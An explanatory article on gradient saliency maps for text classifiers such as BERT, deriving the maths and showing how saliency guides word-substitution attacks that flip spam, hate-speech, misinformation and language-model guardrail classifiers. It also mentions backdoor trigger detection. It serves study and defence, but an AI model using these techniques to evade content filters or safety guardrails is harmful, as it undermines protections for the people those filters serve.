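# Gradient saliency for text classifiers and its use in building adversarial examples

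## Text classifiers, embeddings and adversarial examples

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. Gradient saliency estimates which words in the text most influenced the result. It uses the gradient, a quantity from calculus that the software for training neural networks routinely computes. People use the method to explain what a classifier did. Attackers also use it to choose which few words to alter to change the result. The altered text is an adversarial example if the classifier gets its class wrong and its correct class has not changed.

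### From a review to a decision

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues used a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with further training on reviews from the site Rotten Tomatoes. The model correctly classified a line from a film review, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", as negative.

To produce that output, the software first splits the line into tokens, the units of text that the model works with. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Common words are single tokens, so this line becomes eleven tokens (ten words and a full stop), plus a marker that BERT adds at each end. The software splits rarer words into pieces called subwords, so "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able".

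Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector stored as one row of a large table. In the smaller standard version of BERT, the vector has 768 numbers. Training sets these numbers. The model looks up the embedding of each input token and adds numbers that mark the token's position. The network therefore receives only a grid of numbers, with eleven rows, one per token, and 768 columns. Each layer then recomputes the grid, and each row takes in information from the others, so the row for "skip" comes to reflect that the thing to skip is a film.

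The classifier produces two raw scores, called logits, one for each class. Suppose they are 1.2 for "negative" and −0.3 for "positive" (the figures are invented). The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. The classifier then picks the class with the higher probability. With two classes, this is the one whose probability is above 0.5, a threshold that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the decision boundary in *Speech and Language Processing*.

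### What a gradient measures

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an input number changes. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a classifier uses six numbers instead of embeddings, including the counts of positive and negative words in a review. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For a review with three positive words and two negative ones, the logit for "positive" is 0.833 and the probability is 0.70. The gradient of the logit with respect to the count of negative words is the weight on that count, −5. One more negative word, with everything else held fixed, therefore lowers the logit to −4.167 and the probability to under 0.02.

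The probability behaves differently. At 0.70, its gradient with respect to the same count is about −1.06, so extrapolating to one extra word gives a probability of −0.36, which is impossible. The gradient gives only the slope at the starting point, but the curve from logits to probabilities flattens as the probability nears zero. A neural network such as BERT has far more nonlinearities than this small model, so the same caution applies to its logits too. A gradient is reliable for small changes, and how well it predicts larger ones depends on the network.

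With many input numbers, the gradient is a list of such rates, one for each number. The film review enters BERT as 11 × 768 = 8,448 embedding numbers. Backpropagation finds the rates for all of them in a single backward pass, whereas nudging each number in turn would take 8,448 runs of the network. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying the rates of successive steps together. Training uses backpropagation to find out how the network's weights should change. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* that it works equally well for computing how the output responds to a change in the input, and that attacks make wide use of this. Each token thus gets its own gradient vector of 768 numbers. The length of this vector, the gradient magnitude, is a common score for how much the token matters.

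### When an altered text counts as adversarial

An adversarial text changes the classifier's prediction without changing the true label. For example, changing "film" to "films" in the line about Philip Glass switches the prediction of the classifier that Morris and colleagues attacked to "positive", though no reader would take the new line for praise.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, define an adversarial example by three conditions. The classifier *F* gives the original text *x* its true label *y*, so *F(x)* = *y*; it gives the altered text *x′* a wrong label, so *F(x′)* ≠ *y*; and people cannot perceive the difference between *x* and *x′*. The last condition comes from work on images and, taken literally, is too strong for text, because two different strings of words are never entirely indistinguishable, as Morris and colleagues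 observe. They replace it with a set of constraints: the altered text should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original and look unmodified. Which of these apply depends on the attacker's goal. Somebody who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar. Somebody who distributes an illegal PDF doesn't need the text to look unmodified, because the readers know that the file has changed and don't mind.

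Replacing a word with a synonym can change a text's correct label even though the meaning stays the same, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" and the task is to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time.

Running the classifier shows whether its answer has changed, but checking whether the true label has changed is harder. A program that could do so reliably would itself be a better classifier than the one under attack. Automated attacks therefore assume that the true label stays the same, an assumption that *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) states outright, and restrict the edits to make this plausible. In that paper's experiments, substitutes came from WordNet, a lexical database of English; HowNet, a knowledge base built on small units of meaning; or a word's nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings that places synonyms closer together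 and antonyms further apart. A substitute had to be the same part of speech as the word it replaced, and the new text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity to the old. No word could change twice, and function words such as "the" could not change at all. Some other attacks cap the number of words or characters that may differ.

These stand-ins let through changes that alter the meaning. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two well-known synonym attacks preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 with 4 as the pass mark. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70. One attack changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". They then took the better of the two attacks, TextFooler, raised its similarity thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 for words and to 0.98 for whole sentences, and added a grammar checker.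 With these changes, people mostly agreed that the meaning was preserved, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell from between 85 and 95 per cent, depending on the dataset, to between 5 and 15 per cent. The lower figures may understate how vulnerable BERT is, since thresholds high enough to block bad substitutes also block some good ones, but most of the original success clearly came from lax constraints.

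In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people whether reviews were positive or negative. Nine word-level attacks had altered some of the reviews, and the rest were untouched. People gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals, so the attacks lowered accuracy by about 17 points. Accuracy was 55.4%, close to chance, for two of the attacks, but 85.9% for TextFooler with its old, lax thresholds, which is not significantly different from accuracy on the originals.

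That last number is compatible with the 3.28 for meaning, because "positive" and "negative" are coarse labels, and a review can lose much of its sense and keep its sentiment. In fact-checking, though, one changed word can turn a true claim into a false one. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that succeeded on 97.16% of texts across several misinformation tasks. The attack takes its substitutes from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks and proposes words that fit the surrounding sentence, whatever the missing word meant. People who judged a sample of the attack's fact-checking texts found that 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed meaning, and the rest were nonsensical. For example, the claim that Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" became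 "stopped being pants". Nearly all of the sample came from attacks on one classifier, an adversarially trained RoBERTa (a relative of BERT). For fact-checking attacks on that classifier, the automatic score for similarity of meaning was 0.84 out of 1.

### Pixels and tokens

Much of this trouble is peculiar to language. An image is a grid of numbers, and each number can move by a small amount. The simplest gradient attack on images, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to every pixel and shifts each pixel by a tiny fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the error:

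*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

Here *L* is the error and ∇ₓ*L* its gradient. In the best-known demonstration, which Chai and colleagues retell, a network labels a photograph as a panda with a probability of 57.7%. After the shift, the photograph looks the same, but the network labels it as a gibbon with a probability of 99.3%. The gradient is well suited to this task because it describes the effect of small changes, and pixel values can be changed by small amounts. Because no pixel changes by more than ε, the limit is a single number that a program can enforce.

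Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one by an arbitrarily small amount. Moving the embedding of "film" slightly along its gradient will almost certainly produce a point that matches no row of the embedding table, and therefore no text that anyone could type. The attacker has to switch to another row, perhaps a distant one, and a reader will see the change. The gradient at the starting point may also predict the effect of that switch as poorly as it did in the earlier example, where it gave a probability of −0.36.

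The same gap appears in recent work on guardrail classifiers, which screen what goes into or comes out of a language model. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies formal verification to classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and finds that each has regions of its internal vector space where it classifies harmful content as harmless. An attacker would still need a text whose vector falls inside such a region to exploit it.

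The list of possible texts is finite, so an attacker can search it, but it is very long. Yoo and colleagues calculate that a text with *W* words, each with *T* possible substitutes, has (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 altered versions. For the ten words about Philip Glass, with ten substitutes each, that is about 26 billion. No attack tries them all, and saliency is one way to decide which to try first.

### Access, queries and success rates

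An attacker's search methods depend on their access to the victim classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the outputs. Terms for intermediate cases vary. Fazla and colleagues call an attack grey-box when the attacker sees probabilities as well as decisions, Yoo and colleagues count that as black-box, and Xu and colleagues use "grey" to mean something else. Gradient saliency requires a backward pass. An attacker who lacks the victim's parameters can run one on a substitute model, but the result may not carry over to the victim.

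All of these attacks are forms of evasion in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Evasion changes the input without changing the classifier, while poisoning corrupts the data used to train the classifier.

Each submission of a text to the victim is a query, and an attack's efficiency is usually measured by the number of queries it makes. Attacks that make more queries generally succeed more often, but the improvement can require many more queries. Yoo and colleagues tested search methods against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, using substitute words from WordNet. A simple greedy search, which repeatedly makes the single most damaging change, succeeded on 63.2% of texts with an average of 1,480 queries. Particle swarm optimisation, a more elaborate search, succeeded on 74.9% with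 an average of 28,971 queries.

Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of attempted texts on which the attack changes the classifier's decision within its constraints. Normally, the attack is tried only on texts that the classifier got right. Some authors report the accuracy after the attack instead. If a classifier is right on 90% of texts and an attack succeeds on 80% of those, the accuracy after the attack is 18%.

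An attack's success rate means little without the constraints on the attack. The same greedy search on the same BERT classifier succeeded on 39.5% of Yelp reviews when the substitutes came from embedding neighbours, and on 93.2% when they came from HowNet.

### Where these attacks matter

Classifiers that help decide whether a writer's text reaches an audience are obvious targets. Chai and colleagues collect results from 2022 to 2024 for several of them. Lookalike letters and invisible characters cut one hate speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. Character edits lowered a spam filter's F1 score, which reflects both missed spam and false alarms, from 82% to 44%. A misinformation classifier's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 22.7%. Synonym swaps lowered the score of a detector of machine-generated text from 99.63% to 51.06%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The studies differ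 in their constraints, so the drops can't be used to rank the four kinds of classifier by weakness.

A newer use of text classifiers is filtering the output of language models. Many of these filters are large language models themselves, but small classifiers remain an alternative. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one with 0.3 billion parameters, an encoder of the same general type as BERT, and compares it with guard models of 7 to 27 billion parameters.

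The setting also affects how much clumsy wording matters. Spam and fake news must work on a human reader after passing the filter, so Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that a text is no real threat if people misread it or recognise it as machine-altered. In their survey, people judged 60.3% of the altered reviews to be computer-altered. A user trying to get forbidden instructions out of a language model is more like the reader of the illegal PDF, and will accept odd wording as long as the instructions are intact.

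## The gradient magnitude of a token

A saliency map gives each token a single score, here the length of its gradient vector. Take a text of *n* tokens with embeddings *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, and let *f* be the output of interest, usually the logit of one class. Write *g*ᵢ = ∂*f*/∂*e*ᵢ for the gradient with respect to the embedding of token *i*. The token's saliency is

*s*ᵢ = ‖*g*ᵢ‖ = √(*g*ᵢ,₁² + *g*ᵢ,₂² + … + *g*ᵢ,*d*²)

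where *d* is the number of dimensions. This exact score is still in use. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, compute it for the logit of the predicted class, as part of a method for spotting trigger words that an attacker has planted in a model's training data.

This example uses an invented classifier with two-dimensional embeddings so that the calculation can be done by hand. Its input is the review "plot not dull", and *f* is its score for "negative review".

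| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | (−1, 1) | (1.3, 0) | 1.30 |
| plot | (1, 1) | (−0.9, 0.9) | 1.27 |
| dull | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.13 |

For "plot", the magnitude is √(0.81 + 0.81) ≈ 1.27. In the map, "not" ranks first, "plot" second and "dull" last, but their magnitudes are close. Squaring removes the minus sign from the gradient of "plot". The embeddings don't appear in the formula, but they affect the magnitude indirectly, because a different embedding would generally have a different gradient.

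### What the length means

Suppose that the embedding of token *i* moves by a small vector δ while the other embeddings stay where they are. The first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new output with a linear function:

*f*(*e*ᵢ + δ) ≈ *f*(*e*ᵢ) + *g*ᵢ · δ

The dot product *g*ᵢ · δ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. It is the first-order change in *f*. For a smooth function, the error of the approximation shrinks with the square of the length of δ, so it is negligible for small enough moves. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the dot product:

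|*g*ᵢ · δ| ≤ ‖*g*ᵢ‖ ‖δ‖

The two sides are equal when δ points in the same direction as *g*ᵢ or in the opposite direction. If δ has length 1, the right-hand side is ‖*g*ᵢ‖, so the gradient magnitude is the largest first-order change in the output that moving the token's embedding by a distance of 1 can cause.

In the example, moving "not" by one unit in the direction (1, 0) raises *f* by 1.3, to first order, and moving it the other way lowers *f* by 1.3. Moving it in the direction (0, 1) leaves *f* unchanged to first order. For "plot", the direction that raises *f* most is (−0.71, 0.71), with an increase of 1.27, and a move in the direction (0.71, 0.71) has no first-order effect. The magnitude is therefore the largest first-order increase that a one-unit move in any direction can produce, and a token with a high score can still be insensitive to most moves.

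*Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) gives a common explanation of the score, which is that it picks out the words that need to change least to change the class score most. The inequality makes this precise, since the shortest move that raises *f* by *c* has, to first order, length *c*/‖*g*ᵢ‖. Raising *f* by 0.5 takes a move of length 0.38 for "not" and 0.44 for "dull".

The figure of 1.3 is a first-order estimate. The embeddings in the example are only 1.1 to 1.4 units long, so a unit-length move is large, and the true change in *f* could be far from 1.3. It is safer to read the magnitude as a rate. For example, a move of length 0.01 changes *f* by at most about 0.013. A move along the gradient also rarely ends at another word's embedding, so the score for "not" can't be used to predict the effect of any particular substitute.

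Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use the same two steps to study why large language models respond differently to prompts with the same meaning. Their *f* is the log probability of the correct answer, and their δ is the difference between the model's internal vectors for two such prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the gradient was larger in the early layers than in the later ones, but the distance between the prompts' vectors grew from almost 0 to about 70, so the product of the two rose. Liu and Chu call this product an upper bound on the change in log probability, but it bounds only the first-order part of that change, and the remainder matters more as the vectors move apart. The product correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, so it may be a useful estimate even where it fails as a bound.

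### From pixels to words

In the 1990s, researchers scored the inputs of neural networks by their squared derivatives, a method called sensitivity analysis. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed explaining a single decision with the gradient of the class probability at the input being classified, and treated features with large absolute gradient values as influential.

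The version that spread through deep learning comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They started from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight naturally measures its importance. Near a given image, a Taylor expansion approximates a deep network with a linear function whose weights are the gradient. A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives, of which they kept the largest in absolute value. They also used the resulting maps to locate objects in an image recognition competition. Their entry had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on images with the objects' positions marked. They had trained their network only on class labels, so the gradients clearly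 held some information about where the object was.

A token is like a colour pixel with hundreds of channels. Within a year, Denil, Demiraj and colleagues applied the method to film reviews in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014). They took the gradient of the training loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), using the opposite of the network's prediction as the true label. They scored each word by the size of its gradient, scored sentences in a similar way, and built summaries from the highest-scoring sentences.

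Later work more often cites *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015), which was published at a conference in 2016. Its maps showed each word as a row of 60 cells rather than a single number, with one cell for the absolute derivative with respect to each dimension of the word's embedding. For "I hate the movie", the paper compared a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, with two versions of the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains. All three had their largest derivatives at "hate", and the LSTM that read in both directions had almost none elsewhere.

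Others then reduced the row to a single score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) credits Li and colleagues with averaging or summing the absolute values, and traces the use of the Euclidean length to papers from 2018 and 2019. But Arras, Horn and colleagues had already scored words by the square of this length in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016). Squaring leaves the order of the tokens unchanged but exaggerates the gaps between them.

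### Computing the map

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, set out the procedure for a BERT classifier:

1. Split the text into tokens and look up their embeddings.
2. Run the network forward on the embeddings and pick out the logit of one class.
3. Run backpropagation from that logit to the embeddings. The result is a grid of the same shape as the input, with one row per token.
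4. Take the Euclidean length of each row.

When BERT splits a word into pieces, Chiang and Lee give the whole word the highest score among them. If "un", "watch" and "able" scored 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, "unwatchable" would score 0.9.

Step 3 computes the gradient with respect to the copies of the embeddings that the network received, not the table rows they came from. If "film" occurs twice in a review, the two copies are identical but get different gradients because their positions differ. The gradient with respect to the table row would be the sum of the two, which doesn't distinguish between the occurrences.

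Computing the whole gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, contrast this with occlusion, which sets one word's embedding to zero, runs the network again and records the change in the output. Occlusion needs a separate forward pass for every word. A recurrent network processes one word per step, so for a 100-word text the gradient map takes about 200 steps and occlusion about 10,000.

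The choice of output in step 2 varies. Chiang and Lee use the logit of the true class and Das and colleagues use that of the predicted class, which are the same whenever the classifier is right. Others use the probability or the training loss. If the classifier has a single logit and turns it into a probability *p*, the choice doesn't affect how tokens rank within a text. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times *p*(1 − *p*), which is the same for every token. The choice does affect comparisons between texts, because this factor changes with *p*. It is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, so a confident prediction has small probability gradients for every token. With two or more logits, the gradient of a probability also depends on the gradients of the other classes' logits, so the choice of output can change the ranking within a text.

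### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient magnitude measures how strongly the score would respond if the word's embedding moved. People usually read a saliency map as showing how far each word, as it stands, pushed the score up or down, which is a different quantity. The two are easy to confuse. Liu and Chu, for example, derive the inequality correctly but then describe the gradient's magnitude as the input's "overall contribution" to the log probability.

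The difference is clearest in a linear classifier. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the gradient for the count of negative words is always −5, but the count contributes −10 to the logit when there are two negative words and 0 when there are none. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) also notes that in a linear classifier of word frequencies, a word's squared-gradient score is its squared weight, whatever the document contains.

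A gradient's length also has no sign, so the 1.30 for "not" is the same whether the word pushes the review towards "negative" or away from it. Arras and colleagues saw this problem in 2016 with a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They compared squared gradient lengths with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network to divide the output itself, rather than its gradient, among the inputs. In a post about space, the word "ride" had a strongly negative relevance for topics other than motorcycles. Its gradient score was necessarily positive and so could not show that the word counted against those topics.

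They also took posts that the classifier had got wrong and deleted words, starting with those that scored lowest for the true topic. With relevance propagation, the lowest scores are negative and belong to words that count against the true topic, so deleting them corrected many of the errors. With gradient scores, the deletions had less effect than deleting words at random. The lowest gradient scores are close to zero and belonged to words with little influence in either direction, as they should if the score measures sensitivity. When the researchers deleted the words with the highest gradient scores from correctly classified posts, accuracy fell much faster than with random deletions, so sensitivity and influence were related in this classifier. Accuracy fell faster still when they chose the words by relevance propagation.

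A word can also matter a lot and have a small gradient. Li and colleagues tested their networks on the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the simple recurrent network, the large derivatives were all in the second clause, and "I hate the movie" had almost no weight in the saliency map. Yet the network classified the sentence as very negative. It confidently classified the second clause alone as positive, so the first clause must have decided the result. Li and colleagues attributed the failure to first derivatives being only a rough approximation in a highly nonlinear network. This can happen when a strong word pushes part of the network to a level where its output flattens out, so that small changes to the word make no difference even though removing it would.

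A large gradient can also be misleading, because sensitivity need not imply relevance and "might imply pure noise" (*Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, 2021). A network's output can change sharply along input directions in which real text never varies, and the gradient magnitude includes those directions too.

### Classifiers that average

For one family of classifiers, the gradient magnitude tells the tokens apart not at all. These classifiers average the embeddings and pass the result to some function *h*, which may be a single weighted sum or a deep network. With *m* = (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)/*n* for the average, the proof takes two lines:

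*f* = *h*(*m*)

*g*ᵢ = ∂*f*/∂*e*ᵢ = (1/*n*) ∇*h*(*m*)

The right-hand side of the second line doesn't contain *i*, so every token has the same gradient and therefore the same magnitude, and the saliency map is flat.

The words can still contribute very differently. For example, a new classifier, *h*(*m*) = 3(*m*₁ − *m*₂), can be applied to the three embeddings from "plot not dull", where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two entries of their average. The 3 cancels the division by three tokens, so each token adds its first entry minus its second. "Not" contributes −2, "plot" 0 and "dull" 0.5, for a total of −1.5, which counts against "negative review". All three gradients are (1, −1), with magnitude 1.41. Replacing the embedding of "plot" with zeros would leave the output unchanged, yet "plot" has the same gradient magnitude as "not".

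The flat map is correct as a measure of sensitivity. An averaging classifier uses only the mean of the token embeddings, so a small change to the embedding of "plot" has the same effect as an identical change to that of "not". The words differ in where their embeddings lie, and a score that uses only the gradient leaves that out.

In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) averaged BERT's internal vectors for a sentence and trained small classifiers to predict properties such as its length or the tense of its main verb. To find which tokens carried the information, they took the gradient with respect to the average and computed its dot product with each token's vector. All tokens in a sentence share this gradient, so their scores differ only because their vectors do. Gradient magnitudes would have given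 every token in a sentence the same score.

In 2019, Arras and colleagues trained tiny LSTMs to add two numbers hidden in a sequence of number pairs. At the two relevant steps, the first entry held a number to add and the second was zero. At all other steps, the first entry was zero and the second held an irrelevant number. They left the plain gradient out of their results because it performed poorly. This is probably because an ideal adder for this task just sums the first entries, and a sum, like an average, has the same gradient at every step. Here that gradient is (1, 0), whether or not the step is relevant.

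### Why a transformer's map is not flat

In BERT and other transformers, tokens affect one another before the classifier combines them, mainly through attention. Each position takes a weighted average of vectors from all positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes each token as having a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets the weight on the other's value.

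A single, stripped-down attention step is enough to break the proof. Replace the plain average with *m* = *a*₁*e*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*e*ₙ, where the weight *a*ᵢ is proportional to exp(*u* · *e*ᵢ), the weights add up to 1, and *u* is a fixed vector that plays the part of the query. Differentiating *f* = *h*(*m*) now gives

*g*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ [∇*h* + (∇*h* · (*e*ᵢ − *m*)) *u*]

The gradient for a token now depends on its own weight and embedding. The first term in the brackets reflects the change in what the token adds to the average, and the second reflects the change in how much attention it gets. If *u* is zero, every weight is 1/*n*, the second term disappears, and the map is flat again. With *u* = (1, 0) and the same *h* and embeddings as before, the magnitudes change from 1.41 for all three tokens to 0.28 for "not", 1.88 for "plot" and 2.41 for "dull". The magnitude for "not" drops because its weight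 in the average is now only 0.06.

A full transformer repeats such steps over many layers, each with several sets of weights, and also passes every token's vector through nonlinear functions. The gradients at the embeddings therefore generally differ from token to token, even if the classifier averages the vectors at the end. They still measure sensitivity rather than contribution. In the small attention example, "plot" has the second-highest score even though it contributes nothing directly to *h*, because its two entries cancel.

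The gradient magnitude also depends on the layer at which it is taken. If the classifier averages the last layer's vectors, the gradient at that layer has the same magnitude for every token. Many BERT classifiers instead read only the last-layer vector of the [CLS] marker at the front of the text, so the gradient at that layer is zero for every word. The words have nonzero gradients only at earlier layers, where they can still affect the marker through attention.

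## Why no token-level map is canonical

In the review "plot not dull", the gradient at "not" is the longest, followed by those at "plot" and "dull". This order holds for the Euclidean length of the gradient of one output, taken at one point in the network. Researchers differ in how they measure length, which output they use, and where in the network they take the gradient, and changing any of these can reorder the words. A saliency map would be canonical if the classifier determined every such choice.

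### From a vector to a number

The invented gradients are (1.3, 0) for "not", (−0.9, 0.9) for "plot" and (0.8, 0.8) for "dull". The embeddings are (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). Common reductions give these scores:

| Reduction | not | plot | dull | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length (L2) | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.13 | not, plot, dull |
| Sum of absolute values (L1) | 1.30 | 1.80 | 1.60 | plot, dull, not |
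| Mean | 0.65 | 0 | 0.80 | dull, not, plot |
| Gradient times input | −1.30 | 0 | 1.20 | dull, plot, not |
| Absolute value of gradient times input | 1.30 | 0 | 1.20 | not, dull, plot |
| Length of the elementwise product | 1.30 | 1.27 | 0.89 | not, plot, dull |

Three words have six possible orders, and five of them appear in the table.

L1 and L2 both give the largest first-order change in the output, but under different limits on the move. L2 allows any move of Euclidean length up to 1. L1 allows each coordinate to move independently by up to 1, which is the limit that the fast gradient sign method puts on pixels. For "plot", the best move under the L1 limit is (−1, 1), which raises the output by 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. This move has length 1.41, so it exceeds the L2 limit. For "not", moving the second coordinate as well doesn't increase the change, because that coordinate has no first-order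 effect. L1 therefore favours gradients that spread over many coordinates. With 768 dimensions, the L1 score of a perfectly even gradient is about 28 times its L2 score, while the two scores are equal for a gradient with a single nonzero entry.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models*, use L1 and divide each word's score by the total for the sentence. "Plot", "dull" and "not" get shares of 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. Dividing by the total keeps the ranking but removes the scale, so a text with uniformly tiny gradients can produce the same map as one with uniformly large gradients. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tried both L1 and the square of L2 and reported whichever did better.

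The mean measures the response to raising every coordinate by the same amount. For "plot", the gradient's two entries cancel. This direction has no obvious significance, since the individual coordinates of a trained embedding generally have no agreed meaning.

A token's gradient-times-input score is the rate at which the output changes as the token's embedding is stretched. If the embedding grows by 1%, the output changes by about 1% of the score. The negative of the score is a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the embedding shrank to zero. For "not", the estimate is a rise of 1.3 in the output for "negative review", so "not" counts against that class relative to the zero vector. The gradient at "plot" is perpendicular to its embedding, so stretching that embedding has no first-order effect.

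The sign of this score can conflict with the sign of the mean, as it does for "not". In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) often found such conflicts in LSTMs trained to detect sepsis in invented patient notes. One network correctly classified a note containing "negative for infection" as non-septic. Gradient times input gave "negative" and "infection" positive scores for that class, whereas the sum of the gradient's entries, which always has the same sign as their mean, gave signs that made no sense. Multiplying by the embedding can reverse a score's sign because embedding entries can be negative.

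Gradient times input also discards information. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, used a version of it to explain a classifier of cancer pathology reports. They noted that it removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the embedding, which describes turning the embedding towards some unknown location, and they knew of no simple way to interpret that part. An attacker who wants to turn one word into another may need it.

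Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MASE*, defend the restriction to stretching. Their method estimates saliency without a backward pass by scaling each embedding by a random factor near 1 and fitting a linear approximation to the outputs. As the changes in scale shrink, each word's coefficient approaches its gradient times input. They argue that noise in arbitrary directions produces meaningless inputs, whereas scaling keeps each word's direction. But a stretched embedding still corresponds to no word in the vocabulary, so their argument gives a reason to prefer scaling without showing that it produces realistic inputs. They also normalise the embeddings first so that long vectors don't count for more. In the running example, measuring the response per unit of length gives 1.07 for "dull" and −0.92 for "not", so "dull" now has the larger absolute value.

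Some papers use the name "gradient times input" for a different score. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the gradient and the embedding entry by entry, then takes the Euclidean length of the result. This removes the sign and prevents the entries from cancelling, so "plot" gets 1.27 instead of 0. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and reports that the length always worked better than the average of the entries in its tests, which used saliency maps to guide the training of a translation model. For gradient times input, that average is the dot product divided by the number of dimensions, the score that Sushil and colleagues preferred for their classifiers.

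### Which output to differentiate

With a single logit, the logit and the probability *p* give the same order, because their gradients differ only by the factor *p*(1 − *p*). Many binary classifiers instead have two logits, *z*₁ and *z*₂. The softmax probability depends only on their difference:

∇*p*₁ = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)(∇*z*₁ − ∇*z*₂)

In a two-class classifier, the gradients of the probability and the logit difference rank tokens in the same order, which may differ from the order given by the gradient of *z*₁ alone. Adding the same function of the input to both logits can change the gradient of *z*₁ but leaves every probability unchanged. A saliency map of one logit therefore partly reflects something that has no effect on any prediction.

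With more classes, the gradient of a class's probability is

∇*p*_c = *p*_c(∇*z*_c − Σ_k *p*_k ∇*z*_k)

Suppose the probabilities of "negative", "neutral" and "positive" are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and each token has a one-dimensional embedding. Token A has logit gradients of 2, 2 and 0 for the three classes, and token B has 1, −1 and 0. For the "negative" logit, A scores 2 and B scores 1. For the probability of "negative", A scores 0.5 × (2 − 1.8) = 0.1 and B scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45. A raises the "negative" and "neutral" logits equally, so it barely changes the probability of "negative". The cross-entropy loss for "negative" ranks the tokens by magnitude in the same order as the probability, because its gradient is the probability's gradient divided by −0.5.

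A map of the difference between two logits shows what separates one class from another. Arras and colleagues (2025) studied how language models choose between singular and plural verbs by differentiating the logit of the predicted form minus that of the alternative.

The same approach works when a language model serves as a text classifier, but someone must choose which tokens count as each answer. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four models to classify 768 patients' diabetes risk as HIGH or LOW from their records. The models' vocabularies contain several single-token variants of each answer, such as different capitalisations, so the researchers summed the probabilities of each answer's variants and differentiated log *p*(HIGH) − log *p*(LOW). Leaving out a variant would define a slightly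 different output.

They took the dot product of this gradient with each token's internal vector at several layers. In the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, the high-scoring tokens at the first layer included "glucose", "pregnancies" and the number "148". By layer 29, both the high-scoring tokens and the sizes of their scores had changed, and at the last layer there was almost no attribution left. This is expected because the model computes its answer from the vector of the prompt's final token, much as many BERT classifiers use only the vector of the [CLS] token.

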